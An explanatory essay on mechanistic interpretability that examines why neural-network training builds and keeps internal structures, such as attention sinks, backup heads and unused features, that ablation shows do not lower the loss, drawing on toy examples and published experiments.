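# Why training would build and keep internal structures that do not improve the loss

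## Trained networks and the puzzle of structures that do not help

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers design a training process that adjusts the weights, rather than setting them by hand, and they almost never understand the mechanisms that result (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*). Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out these mechanisms by examining the insides of trained networks. They have found a good deal of regular internal organisation, from single neurons that respond to pictures of cats to groups of components that carry out a recognisable procedure. Here, "structure" means any such organisation.

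Training adjusts a network's weights to lower a measure of error, the loss. Yet researchers can remove some structures from a trained network without measurably raising the loss. There are several competing explanations for why training builds and keeps such structures. More than one is probably right, since "does not help" covers several different situations.

### Loss and gradient descent

A language model receives some text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Trott's *How a model got its weights* uses the example "I like my coffee with cream and". If the next token is "sugar", the loss on it is its surprisal, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, measured in nats. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The training loss is the average over many tokens, so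 a structure that reduces the loss by one nat on one token in a million lowers the average by only a millionth of a nat.

The gradient of the loss, written ∇L, is a list of slopes, one for each weight, that give how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, then computes the slopes again because they may have changed. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the gradient depends on the whole configuration of weights, so a change in one weight can alter the slopes of the others. A change that helps early in training may therefore do nothing, or do harm, later on. Developers often save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which let researchers examine a network at different stages.

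### What researchers find inside a transformer

Weights stay fixed once training ends. Activations are the temporary numbers that the network computes from them for each new input. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every token position has its own list of activations, the residual stream, and each layer adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write its content after layer ℓ as

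h(ℓ) = h(0) + Σ [Attn(k) + MLP(k)], summed over layers k = 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) encodes the input token. Attn(k) is the joint output of the layer's attention heads, components that bring information from earlier positions to the current one. MLP(k) is the output of a block of neurons that works on each position separately. Since the contributions simply add up, a researcher can delete or replace one of them and let the rest of the computation run.

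Many neurons are polysemantic, which means that they respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are properties of the input that the network represents, usually as directions in its activations. The strength of a feature on a given input is the projection of the activations onto its direction. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be "causally relevant" to the concept it stands for, which rules out features with no effect on the output. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, count any linear component of the residual stream as a feature. The puzzle depends on this looser definition, because it allows features that do not affect the output.

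A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. The best-known example continues repeated sequences. In the sequence A B C A B, one attention head first copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, another head uses that information to find the position of C and raises the probability that C comes next.

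Most of the evidence about such structures comes from probes and ablation. A probe is a simple model trained to read a property off the network's activations. Its success shows that the information is present, but as Barez and colleagues stress, later layers may never use it, and it may be left over from earlier processing. Ablation is a more direct test of use, in which the researcher removes a component, or replaces its activation with an average, and sees what changes.

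Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, show how this works for subject-verb agreement. After "The key to the cabinet", a competent model gives "is" a higher probability than "are". Let G be the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, averaged over many such sentences. The researchers replace a component's activation with its average and measure G again. The component's necessity is the fraction of G that is lost, which is 0 if nothing changes and 1 if the preference for the right verb vanishes. This score covers only one behaviour, and few tokens in ordinary text are verbs whose number is in doubt, so a component could score close to 1 and still have a tiny effect on the average loss.

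### The puzzle, and an equation that dissolves half of it

Gradient descent changes weights to lower the loss, so a structure that takes many coordinated weights to build but does not lower the loss seems to need a special explanation. Possible examples are common. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) compares twelve ways of scoring whether an attention head is inactive and finds that, on average, more than 12% of heads are. Ablating these heads in the contexts where they are inactive keeps accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, within 1% of the original.

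Part of the puzzle comes from a hidden assumption, namely that training selects finished structures according to what they contribute. It does nothing of the kind. Consider gradient flow, the idealised version of gradient descent in which the steps become infinitely small. If θ stands for all the weights together, Nguyen and Montúfar (2026), in *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow*, write it as dθ/dt = −∇L. Now let s be any smooth measure of how strongly a structure is present, such as the average attention that a head pays to the preceding token. The chain rule gives ds/dt = ∇s · dθ/dt, and therefore

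ds/dt = −∇s · ∇L.

The dot means to multiply the two slopes for each weight and add up the products. The structure grows when its gradient points, on balance, against the gradient of the loss, so that the weight changes that lower the loss also happen to strengthen the structure. The right-hand side depends only on the current weights, not on whether the finished network will need the structure.

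One example is a network with two weights, a and b, that outputs (a + b) times its input. The correct output equals the input, and the loss at input 1 is ½(a + b − 1)². The slope of the loss with respect to each weight is a + b − 1, so if both weights start at zero, they grow at the same rate until each reaches ½ and the loss is zero. The weight b, which represents the structure in question, grew because increasing it lowered the loss, even though a = 1 and b = 0 would also give zero loss.

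The equation also covers structures that do not affect the output. Suppose a network uses one weight, w, in two places, and only the first affects the output. The loss is ½(w − 1)². Training moves w from 0 to 1, and the activation in the second place grows with it. A probe would read that activation perfectly, but ablating it would not change the output at any checkpoint.

In a third case, the dot product is zero and s does not change. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) shows that gradient flow leaves a quantity unchanged on every dataset if and only if the quantity's gradient is at right angles to every direction in which some data could push the weights. In the two-weight network, the difference a − b meets this condition. If the random starting weights differ by 0.3, the trained weights will also differ by 0.3, whatever the data. Some regularities in a trained network could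 therefore be left over from the starting weights because the loss never acted on them.

The equation only partly explains why training keeps structures that do not improve the loss. Once the network reaches weights at which ∇L is zero, ds/dt is zero for every s, so training on the loss alone does not remove anything. Real training also includes other influences, such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. How quickly these remove structures the network does not use is an empirical question.

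Real training also departs from gradient flow in ways that weaken the link between a structure's growth and its benefit. It estimates the gradient from small batches of data and takes steps of finite size, usually with momentum, which carries over part of earlier updates. In *LCA*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) measured the effects in small image classifiers. They multiplied each weight's movement by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, computed on the whole training set. This splits the change in loss at every step into one contribution per weight. At an average step, only 50 to 58% of the weights that had any effect were lowering the loss. In one of the networks, the first and last layers raised the loss over training as a whole, consistently across ten runs, while the layers between them lowered it. These networks were tiny by current standards, and the percentages may not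 carry over to language models. Still, the result shows that we can't conclude that moving a weight helped just because training moved it.

### Four readings of "does not improve the loss"

An ablation result applies to one checkpoint and one set of test data, and at least four different situations can explain why the loss is unchanged after an ablation.

The structure may be useful, but not on the data tested. The result for inactive heads comes from a multiple-choice exam, and a model could still answer that exam well while getting worse at predicting computer code or a rarely used language.

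A structure may also have been useful earlier in training but have no benefit now. Yao and colleagues found that a circuit changed during training in Pythia-1b, an open model with public checkpoints. The model learned agreement within the first 2% of training and remained good at it, but two attention heads controlled the behaviour early on and a different head did so later. If a structure loses its function in such a reorganisation and nothing removes it, the history of training explains why it is there, and the structure is called a vestigial circuit.

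A structure can also be useful but redundant. Trott and a collaborator ablated attention heads that link an ambiguous word such as "lamb" to the word that settles its meaning, as in "marinated lamb". Performance fell but did not collapse, particularly in larger models, where several heads overlapped in what they did. These heads do lower the loss, but when they are missing, other components do the same work.

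The remaining structures provide no benefit at any point in training and are best explained as by-products. Such a structure may have grown through weights shared with something useful, come from which of several equally good solutions the optimizer reached, or survived from the random starting weights.

Ablating a structure at the final checkpoint gives the same null result whether its benefit has ended or never existed, but earlier checkpoints can distinguish the two cases. Trott repeated the ablations at every checkpoint and found no effect early on, before the models could tell the meanings apart, and a clear effect afterwards. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Position* that explaining why a model produced a given output has limited scientific value until someone has also explained why the model developed that behaviour.

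### Unnecessary and never helpful

A feature can lower a network's loss even if the network does not need it, but writers on this subject often infer from the lack of need that the feature never helped. Rofin and colleagues call a feature useless for next-token prediction if some optimal predictor of that token does not compute it. In the board game Othello, for example, a model that predicts legal moves can ignore any square that does not affect which moves are legal next. Because the optimal predictor may differ from the trained network, this definition leaves open whether the feature lowered the loss in the network that learned it.

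In the two-weight network, b is unnecessary because a alone could bring the loss to zero. But b lowered the loss throughout training, and setting b to zero at the end raises the loss from 0 to ⅛. By contrast, the second activation in the shared-weight network never lowered the loss, but any value of w that brings the loss to zero also produces that activation.

Examples from trained networks are less clear-cut. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compares learning rules on modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. Networks trained with different rules learn the same algorithm but spread it over different numbers of neurons, so the size of the circuit depends on the learning rule as well as the task. A neuron in one of the larger circuits may contribute to the computation even though a smaller circuit could do the same computation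 without it.

In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra describes image classifiers with neurons that respond strongly to a single class, such as cats. Performance improved when researchers intervened during training to prevent such neurons from forming, even though they look like exactly what a classifier needs. This is strong evidence that the neurons are unnecessary, but it does not establish that they never helped in an ordinary run. Saphra suggests that they may be vestigial, having developed early and later ceased to matter. One equally good network without a structure is enough to show that the structure is unnecessary, but to show that it never helped, researchers have to go back through the checkpoints of the run in which it grew.

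## How a structure's benefit is measured, and how a real benefit is missed

Two ways of measuring the benefit of the weight b in the two-weight network give different results. Setting b to zero after training raises the loss, so the trained network depends on b. But if b is held at zero from the start, the other weight, a, grows to 1 instead and the loss still reaches 0, so training didn't need b.

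Researchers use both methods on real networks. Let θ be the weights from an ordinary training run, and θ′ the weights from a second run in which something stops the structure from forming. Then

removal cost = L(θ with the structure ablated) − L(θ)

suppression cost = L(θ′) − L(θ).

The increase in loss from removing the structure after training measures how much the finished network relies on it, given that all the other weights developed alongside it. The increase in loss from suppressing the structure during training measures how much worse training turns out when it has to lower the loss another way.

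The usual way to suppress a structure is to add a penalty, λs, to the loss, where s measures how strongly the structure is present and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Under gradient flow, s then changes at the rate

ds/dt = −∇s · ∇L − λ|∇s|².

The new term always pushes s down, but it moves every weight that affects s, including weights that other structures share. This can make a useless structure look useful. In the network that uses one weight w in two places, ablating the second activation doesn't change the loss. But a penalty of λ times that activation holds w at 1 − λ and leaves a loss of ½λ², because shrinking w in one place also shrinks it in the other.

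### Class-selective neurons

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested whether image classifiers need neurons that respond mainly to one class. They scored each neuron with a selectivity index,

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is the neuron's average activation on the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its average on the other classes. The index is 0 for a neuron that responds equally to everything and 1 for a neuron that responds to a single class. The researchers added the network's mean index to the loss as a penalty and trained 20 networks from different random starts at each strength.

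In ResNet18, a standard classifier, a moderate penalty cut the mean selectivity index from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy on test images from 51.57% to 53.60%. A stronger penalty cut the index to 0.12 and returned accuracy to its original level, and still stronger penalties reduced accuracy further. The other two networks showed no gain. ResNet20 kept its accuracy when selectivity fell by a factor of 2.5 and lost about 2% when it fell by a factor of 20. A network similar to VGG16, an older design, lost about 0.5% at a factor of 5. Saphra's remark in Quanta Magazine that performance improves without these neurons is therefore right for one of the three networks, though all three learn much more selectivity than their accuracy requires.

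The penalty might have only hidden the selectivity by spreading it over combinations of neurons that the index doesn't measure. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the linear combinations with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum also fell as the penalty grew, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it barely changed. Selectivity close to the output may be hard to avoid in a network trained to predict the class.

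These results concern accuracy on new images, but the puzzle is about the training loss. A penalty can improve performance on new images while worsening the fit to the training images, so the gain in ResNet18 doesn't rule out that selective neurons lowered the training loss.

Ablation studies of the same neurons had given conflicting results. According to Leavitt and Morcos, earlier studies that removed one neuron at a time suggested that selectivity was unimportant or even associated with worse performance, but a study that removed many neurons together suggested that it helped. Another study found that ablating selective neurons lowered accuracy on some classes and raised it on others, which often left overall accuracy unchanged. Average accuracy can therefore hide a real effect even when the test set contains all the relevant images.

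### Syntactic attention

BERT is a masked language model, meaning it learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads attend mainly to words with a grammatical link to the current word, such as the object of a verb. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) found that this pattern appears abruptly during training, together with a steep drop in the loss. Soon afterwards the model gets much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

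To suppress the pattern, the researchers used a parser to label the grammatical links in the training text and penalised strong attention between linked words. They also trained models with a reward for such attention instead, and models in which the penalty ended after the first 3,000 steps. Each figure below is an average over three runs.

| Training | Loss at 100,000 steps | Loss at 300,000 steps | Grammar accuracy at 300,000 steps |
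|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.77 | 1.55 | 75% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 1.55 | 76% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 2.17 | 77% |

The effect of suppressing syntactic attention on BERT's loss depends heavily on when the penalty ends. If it never ends, the loss is 0.21 higher at 300,000 steps. If it ends early, the loss is slightly lower than normal at 100,000 steps and no different at 300,000. The brief penalty tests whether BERT benefits from starting to form the pattern so early. It can't show whether BERT needs syntactic attention, because the pattern still forms once the penalty is gone, sooner and more strongly than usual.

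Longer suppression has lasting effects. At around 6,000 steps, the suppressed models began to improve by a different strategy, which seems to rely on more distant context. When the researchers lifted the penalty well after that point, the usual jump in syntactic attention did not occur. Lifting it in the middle of the change to the new strategy produced the worst models.

Even the permanent penalty is hard to interpret. It discourages attention between linked words for any purpose, and promoting the pattern raised the loss more than suppressing it did. Some of the 0.21 rise in loss could therefore come from forcing attention into an unnatural shape rather than from losing this particular pattern. The grammar scores are better evidence that the pattern itself matters, since accuracy fell by 13 points when the pattern was suppressed but didn't fall when it was promoted.

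Two models can also reach equal loss while learning different things. Chen and colleagues compared the probabilities that the ordinary and briefly suppressed models gave to the same hidden words. These differed more, on average, than the probabilities from two ordinary runs with different random starts.

The same paper explains why removal can exaggerate a structure's benefit. Suppose one component adds 3 to some direction of the residual stream, a later component subtracts 3, and nothing in between uses the value, so the pair has no net effect. If a researcher ablates only the earlier component, the later one still subtracts 3, which may disrupt everything downstream. The loss then increases a lot, even though the network would work just as well without the pair.

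### Attention sinks

In many language models, attention heads give much of their attention to the first token of the text, whatever it is. Researchers call this token an attention sink. The cause seems to lie in how a head divides its attention. For the token at position i, the head computes a score s_ij for each available position j and turns the scores into weights:

a_ij = exp(s_ij) / Σ_k exp(s_ik).

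The head's output is the average of the positions' value vectors, which hold the content it can copy, weighted by a_ij. The weights must add up to one, so the head must attend to something even if no earlier token is relevant. It can still output almost nothing by putting its weight on a token with a very small value vector. *Abstention and Noise Filtering* (Wang, 2026) reports that the value vector at the first position was on average 0.42 times as long as those at later positions in a model with 124 million parameters, and 0.36 times as long in a model with 350 million.

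Trained models depend on their sinks. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) examined models that save memory by keeping only the most recent tokens. Their perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss, rose sharply as soon as the first tokens were dropped. Keeping four initial tokens alongside the recent ones prevented this. Replacing those four with line breaks worked about as well, so their content hardly mattered. *Separating Stream Stability from Long-Term Recall in Language Models* (2026) replicated the result on texts of 128,000 tokens. Without the sinks, perplexity rose to 5.40 times its value on short texts, an increase in loss of about 1.69 nats. With them, it rose to 1.04 times that value, an increase of about 0.04 nats.

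A more targeted removal is just as destructive. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) switched off a few dimensions of the sink token's activations in multimodal models, and scores fell to zero on every task it lists. Switching off the same dimensions at a random token from another group of candidate sinks had little effect.

A head's attention weights must sum to 1, which helps explain why a token with so little content can matter so much. If a head gives the sink 83% of its weight, deleting the sink multiplies every other weight by 1/0.17, or about 5.9. A head that was adding almost nothing to the residual stream now adds a lot of irrelevant content.

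Sinks can also distort measurements of other structures. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) ablated a direction related to yes-or-no answers at every position in 19 models. Most of the resulting rise in perplexity came from disturbing the first token. When the ablation skipped that token, perplexity rose by at most 1.3% in 18 of the models and by 10% in the remaining one.

Models that never develop strong sinks do at least as well as models that do, even though sinks look essential when judged only by the harm from removing them. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (Qiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) added gates to the attention layers of a model with 15 billion weights. A gate multiplies a head's output by numbers between 0 and 1, which the network computes from the current token, so it can reduce the head's output when that output isn't useful. The average share of attention on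 the first token fell from 46.7% to 4.8%, and perplexity fell from 6.026 to 5.761, which lowers the loss by roughly 0.045 nats.

Other versions of the gate show that most of the gain did not come from removing the sinks.

| Version | Attention on first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| No gate | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| Separate gates for each head's output | 4.8% | 5.761 |
| Gates shared between heads | 30.1% | 5.801 |
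| Gates on the value vectors | 29.7% | 5.820 |
| Gates limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 45.1% | 5.900 |

The gates limited to between 0.5 and 1 leave the sink almost intact and still bring nearly half of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to the gate's extra nonlinearity, which lets the layer compute a wider range of functions. But the gated model had a much larger advantage on very long texts. After the researchers extended the context length to 128,000 tokens, it scored 58.8 on a long-context benchmark, against 31.7 for the ordinary model.

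*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026), which trained models with 7 billion weights from scratch, gives a cleaner comparison because perplexity hardly changed. Gates that depended on the current activations cut the paper's measure of how common sinks are from 46.0% to 4.5%, while perplexity went from 10.1 to 10.0. Gates with fixed settings left the measure above 40%. The researchers conclude that training builds a sink as a makeshift gate when the design doesn't provide a real one. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) tracked smaller models across checkpoints and found that gating kept attention to the first token low throughout training, so these sinks did not form and then disappear.

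Sun and colleagues also made sinks much rarer without using a gate, by computing the training loss only at positions after roughly the first thousand tokens. The sink measure fell to 13.0%, while perplexity stayed at 10.1. They infer that sinks mainly help heads concentrate on nearby words when the context is short.

Wang's experiments separate the structure from the job it does. Wang gave each head an empty slot that can absorb attention and adds nothing to the output, by putting an extra term in the denominator:

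a_ij = exp(s_ij) / (exp(b) + Σ_k exp(s_ik)),

where b is a number that each head learns. In the model with 124 million weights, attention to the first token fell from 6.0% to 0.5%, while the slot took in 31% of all attention. The loss improved by 0.0052 nats, averaged over three pairs of runs with the same random start. The heads clearly still benefited from a way to opt out, and used it much more once it was built in.

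So suppressing sinks is harmless or helpful only if the network has something else to do their job. A penalty, by contrast, blocks a structure without offering a replacement. Timing also matters. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) added gates to finished models during fine-tuning and got worse results than with its own method, perhaps because the change disrupted what the models had already learned. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) points out that the evidence from Qiu and colleagues covers only models of up to 15 billion weights and contexts of up to 128,000 tokens.

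### Components that cover for one another

When a network has backups, removal errs in the opposite direction and understates a structure's benefit. Suppose head A writes 1 to the residual stream whenever it recognises a certain pattern. Head B, in a later layer, reads A's output and writes 1 minus that value. The model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9 if the two outputs sum to 1, and 0.5 if they sum to 0.

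| Heads removed | A writes | B writes | Total | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Both | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Ablating the heads one at a time suggests that neither matters, although A supplies the whole total in the intact network. A researcher can measure A's direct contribution, without B's repair, by removing A while holding B at its original value of 0. The total then drops to 0 and the loss rises by 0.59 nats.

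Real language models can partly compensate for a removed component. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, ablated single attention layers and found that another layer compensated. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same after ablating single heads, in several families of models and on ordinary text. The repair was usually incomplete, varied a lot from one text to another, and sometimes overshot. The increase in loss after a removal is therefore more likely to understate the component's benefit than to be exactly zero.

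Part of the repair happens without a backup head, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard length before making its prediction. Suppose two heads each write 3 in the direction of the correct answer, and the rest of the stream has length 4 at right angles to that direction. The stream's length is √(6² + 4²), or 7.2, so after rescaling to length 1 the component in the answer's direction is 6/7.2 = 0.83. If a researcher removes one head, the length falls to 5 and the component is 3/5 = 0.6. If the stream were still divided by 7.2, the component would be 3/7.2 = 0.42. Rescaling therefore makes up for nearly half of the damage. Rushing and Nanda identify this as one source of self-repair, along with small groups of neurons that counteract the removal.

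It isn't clear why training would produce backup heads. In the example, B writes nothing as long as A works, so B doesn't lower the loss. Dropout doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. It rewards spare capacity by switching off random parts of the network during training, but McGrath and colleagues found compensation in models trained without it.

Single ablations can detect another form of redundancy. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated groups of features in Geneformer, a transformer for data on gene activity in cells, and measured the effects on later features rather than on the loss. Removing three features from the same biological pathway had only 59% of the sum of their separate effects, and for pairs the figure was about 74%. With backups, the joint effect is larger than the sum, as in the example,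 where 0 + 0 becomes 0.59. Kendiukhov saw this in only 7 of 5,000 cases.

Overlap of this sort also makes a feature's apparent benefit depend on what else is missing. Removing the third feature usually made almost no difference once the other two were gone, even though removing it alone had an effect. When someone prunes a network one piece at a time, a piece could seem useless only because of what was removed earlier.

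Testing every combination of components would catch both kinds of redundancy, but it quickly becomes impractical. A model with 1,000 heads has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. So researchers have to guess which components might compensate for one another, or measure direct contributions as in the example.

### Benefits on rare inputs

A structure can also have a large benefit on very few tokens. For example, a feature that recognises an unusual file format might reduce the loss by 2 nats on one token in a million, which would lower the average loss by 0.000002 nats.

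If a structure helps on only one token in a million, a random test sample of 100,000 tokens has about a 90% chance of containing none of those tokens, since (1 − 0.000001)^100,000 ≈ e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.90. Removing the structure would then not increase the measured loss, however carefully the researcher does the ablation. A sample would need about 3 million tokens to have a 95% chance of including at least one.

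Samples of the smaller size are common because they are large enough for most purposes. Wang, for example, used 65,536 tokens to test how well the larger models resisted interference. That is plenty to detect effects of a tenth of a nat, but it would miss the file-format feature about 94% of the time.

A larger sample may still not be enough if the ablation has small side effects on other tokens. Suppose these side effects average out to zero but typically change the loss on a token by 0.01 nats in either direction. The average over n tokens then has a random error of about 0.01/√n. The researcher would need around 100 million tokens to bring that error down to 0.000001 nats, which is half of the benefit.

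Training uses far more data than an ordinary test. The longest runs by Qiu and colleagues used 3.5 trillion tokens, which would include about 3.5 million chances to learn the feature. A feature can form over so many updates even though its effect on the average loss is too small for an ordinary test to detect.

In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks to recover 512 artificial features, some much rarer than others. The number of neurons that responded to a single feature kept rising well after the loss had levelled off. According to the paper, the network was still learning rare features, which take a long time to learn and make little difference to the loss. A researcher who looked only at the loss curve might have concluded that the late neurons served no purpose.

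The solution is to search a large body of text for places where the feature is active and measure how much removing it raises the loss there. In 3 billion tokens there should be about 3,000 such places, and the full 2-nat increase would be obvious. The measurement also has to include later tokens, since a feature active at one position can help with predictions further on.

Measuring loss rather than accuracy also helps. If an ablation lowers the probability of the correct answer from 0.9 to 0.6, the loss rises by 0.41 nats but the model's top answer stays the same. Inactive heads were found to barely affect scores on a multiple-choice exam, but removing them could still have raised the loss in this way on many questions.

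### What a null result licenses

If ablating a structure doesn't change the loss, we can reasonably conclude that the finished network predicts the tested data just as well without it, as long as everything else stays in place. That is often all someone needs to know to make a model smaller or faster. But the structure may still do something in the intact network, since head A did the whole task and removing it didn't change the loss. Removing several such structures together might also raise the loss, as might removing this one when the network is tested on other kinds of text. Measuring the structure's direct contribution, ablating several structures together, and testing on inputs chosen for the structure can each rule out one of these possibilities.

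If suppressing a structure during training doesn't raise the final loss, training didn't need that structure. It may still have helped in the ordinary run, as b did, and the ordinary network may fail without it, as models do without their sinks. Before calling the structure's job unnecessary, a researcher has to check whether something else has taken it over. The researcher also has to check that the suppression worked, because a structure that returns after the penalty ends, as syntactic attention did in BERT, is present in the final network.

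Suppression is also much less sensitive than ablation, because it compares two separate training runs. Even with matched random starts, Wang's three pairs of runs at 350 million weights showed improvements of 0.0013, 0.0271 and 0.0026 nats from the same change. The largest and smallest differ by more than ten thousand times the benefit of the file-format feature. If suppressing a feature that rare has no measurable effect on the average loss, that is almost no evidence that the feature is useless. Ablation can compare the same network on the same few tokens.

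## Features computed for later tokens or through shared weights

A feature can look useless if a researcher checks only its effect on the next-token prediction. In a transformer, the activations at each position help predict the next token, but attention heads at later positions can also read them. The training loss covers all positions, so training can strengthen a feature at position 5 because it improves a prediction at position 50. The network also uses the same weights at every position, so a weight change that helps at position 50 also alters the activations at position 5, even if the alteration isn't useful there. Rofin and colleagues separate these two effects from learning that improves the immediate next-token prediction, and estimate how much each contributes to a given feature.

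### Three parts of the gradient

Let r be the residual stream at position i after layer k. The loss can act on the weights through r or along paths that avoid it. To tell these apart, Rofin and colleagues use stop-gradient, an operation that leaves the value of r unchanged but treats it as a constant when the computer works out the slopes. Let L_j be the loss on the prediction made at position j, and let L_j^sg be the same loss with stop-gradient applied to r. The two losses are equal, but their gradients differ by exactly the part that passes through r. This gives three parts:

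direct = ∇L_i − ∇L_i^sg

pre-cached = Σ_{j≠i} (∇L_j − ∇L_j^sg)

shared = Σ_j ∇L_j^sg

The direct part comes from the prediction at position i. The pre-cached part comes from predictions at later positions, which depend on r through attention. Predictions at earlier positions can't depend on r, so their terms are zero. The shared part never passes through r, but it can still change r by changing weights that help compute r.

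The three parts sum to the full gradient, Σ_j ∇L_j, because each ∇L_j^sg appears once with a minus sign and once with a plus sign. The labels depend on the chosen position, so a signal that is direct for position 50 may be shared for position 5.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by the same weight, w, at two positions, and both inputs are 1, so both activations equal w. The prediction at the first position ignores its activation. The second position outputs the sum of the two activations, and the correct output is 2, so the loss is ½(2w − 2)². At w = 0, the slope of the loss with respect to w is −4, or −2 if stop-gradient holds the first activation constant. So for the first activation, the direct part is 0, the pre-cached part is −2 and the shared part is −2.

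If the second position instead outputs only its own activation, and the correct output is 1, this is the earlier network that uses w in two places but needs it in only one. The first activation then grows only through the shared part.

Ablating the first activation after training distinguishes the two cases. In the first network, the prediction at the first position doesn't change, but the loss at the second rises from 0 to ½. The activation is pre-cached for use at the second position, so a test of the immediate prediction alone would miss its effect. In the second network, the ablation changes nothing, because the activation appears at the first position only through weight sharing and isn't used.

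A large shared part doesn't prove that a feature is useless, though. Half of the slope in the first network was shared, but the second position still needed the first activation. The three parts only describe where the training signal came from, so a researcher needs an ablation to find out what the feature does now.

To apply the split to real features, Rofin and colleagues measure the gap between a feature's current strength, s, and its strength in the finished network, s*, as R = ½(s − s*)². The influence of each part of the gradient is the rate at which it reduces R, added up over training. Positive influence means that the part moved the feature towards its final strength. The researchers can only define the feature once they have the finished network, so they train the network twice, with the same starting weights and data order, and measure the influences during the second run.

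### Myopic and untied training

A more direct way to test the parts is to train without them. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) introduced myopic training, which removes the pre-cached part. Later positions can still read earlier activations, but their losses can't change how the network computes those activations.

Rofin and colleagues add untied training, which uses one set of weights before a chosen position and another set from there on. Gradients still pass back through attention, so pre-caching remains possible. Positions on the same side of the boundary still share weights.

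The researchers tried both methods on two toy tasks, each with ten random tokens followed by ten that depend on them. In Majority, the later tokens come from the most frequent token in the first half. In Conditioned Majority, they come from the tokens that most often followed the token A. The first ten tokens are random, so neither the running count nor a record of where A occurred helps predict them. The table gives accuracy on the first token of the second half, averaged over ten runs.

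| Training | Majority | Conditioned Majority |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 99% |
| Untied | 100% | 100% |
| Myopic | 100% | 76% |
| Myopic and untied | 96% | 76% |

Majority doesn't require pre-caching, because a single attention head can count the tokens when the answer is due. The expected solution to Conditioned Majority has two steps, much like the circuit that continues repeated sequences. In the first step, each position records whether the previous token was A. Training doesn't reward a myopic network for making these records, because they don't improve the prediction at the position that holds them.

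Probes for the useless features in the first half did worst in networks that were both myopic and untied. Allowing either pre-caching or sharing improved them. In Majority, the running count got most of its influence from sharing until the tenth position, where the network first needs it for that position's prediction. In Conditioned Majority, the ordinary networks showed no clear pattern of influence. Rofin and colleagues suspect that these networks learned a shortcut instead of the expected two-step circuit.

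### The Othello board

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares, and each move can turn over some of the opponent's discs. Researchers train transformers on lists of moves, without showing them a board, and use probes to recover the board from the activations. Such a network is often called a world model because it seems to represent the situation that produced the text.

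Rofin and colleagues call an occupied square useful if changing its disc's colour would change the set of legal moves, and useless otherwise. They trained a six-layer transformer on random legal games. Probes recovered useful squares better than useless ones at every layer, and the difference grew with depth. The influences, given here as 95% intervals, may explain this.

| Part of the gradient | Useful squares | Useless squares |
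|---|---|---|
| Direct | 2.85 to 12.38 | −4.69 to 2.74 |
| Pre-cached | −1.99 to 0.66 | 0.55 to 3.05 |
| Shared | 4.80 to 12.48 | 2.93 to 9.91 |
| Combined | 12.14 to 19.05 | 4.42 to 10.07 |

For useless squares, direct influence is indistinguishable from zero, while pre-cached and shared influence are both positive. At the midpoints of the intervals, sharing contributes 6.4 and pre-caching 1.8, so most of the signal seems to arise because the network has to represent the same square in other positions of the game. The intervals are too wide to estimate the ratio precisely.

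Pre-caching still seems to matter for representing the board as a whole. A myopic version of the network trained less stably and never predicted moves as well, and probes recovered much less of the board from it.

These results come from a single training run, so the intervals don't include differences between runs. The researchers also measured influence only for the 16 central squares, at every fourth move. The finding fits their theory well, but it is worth repeating on a larger network with several random starts.

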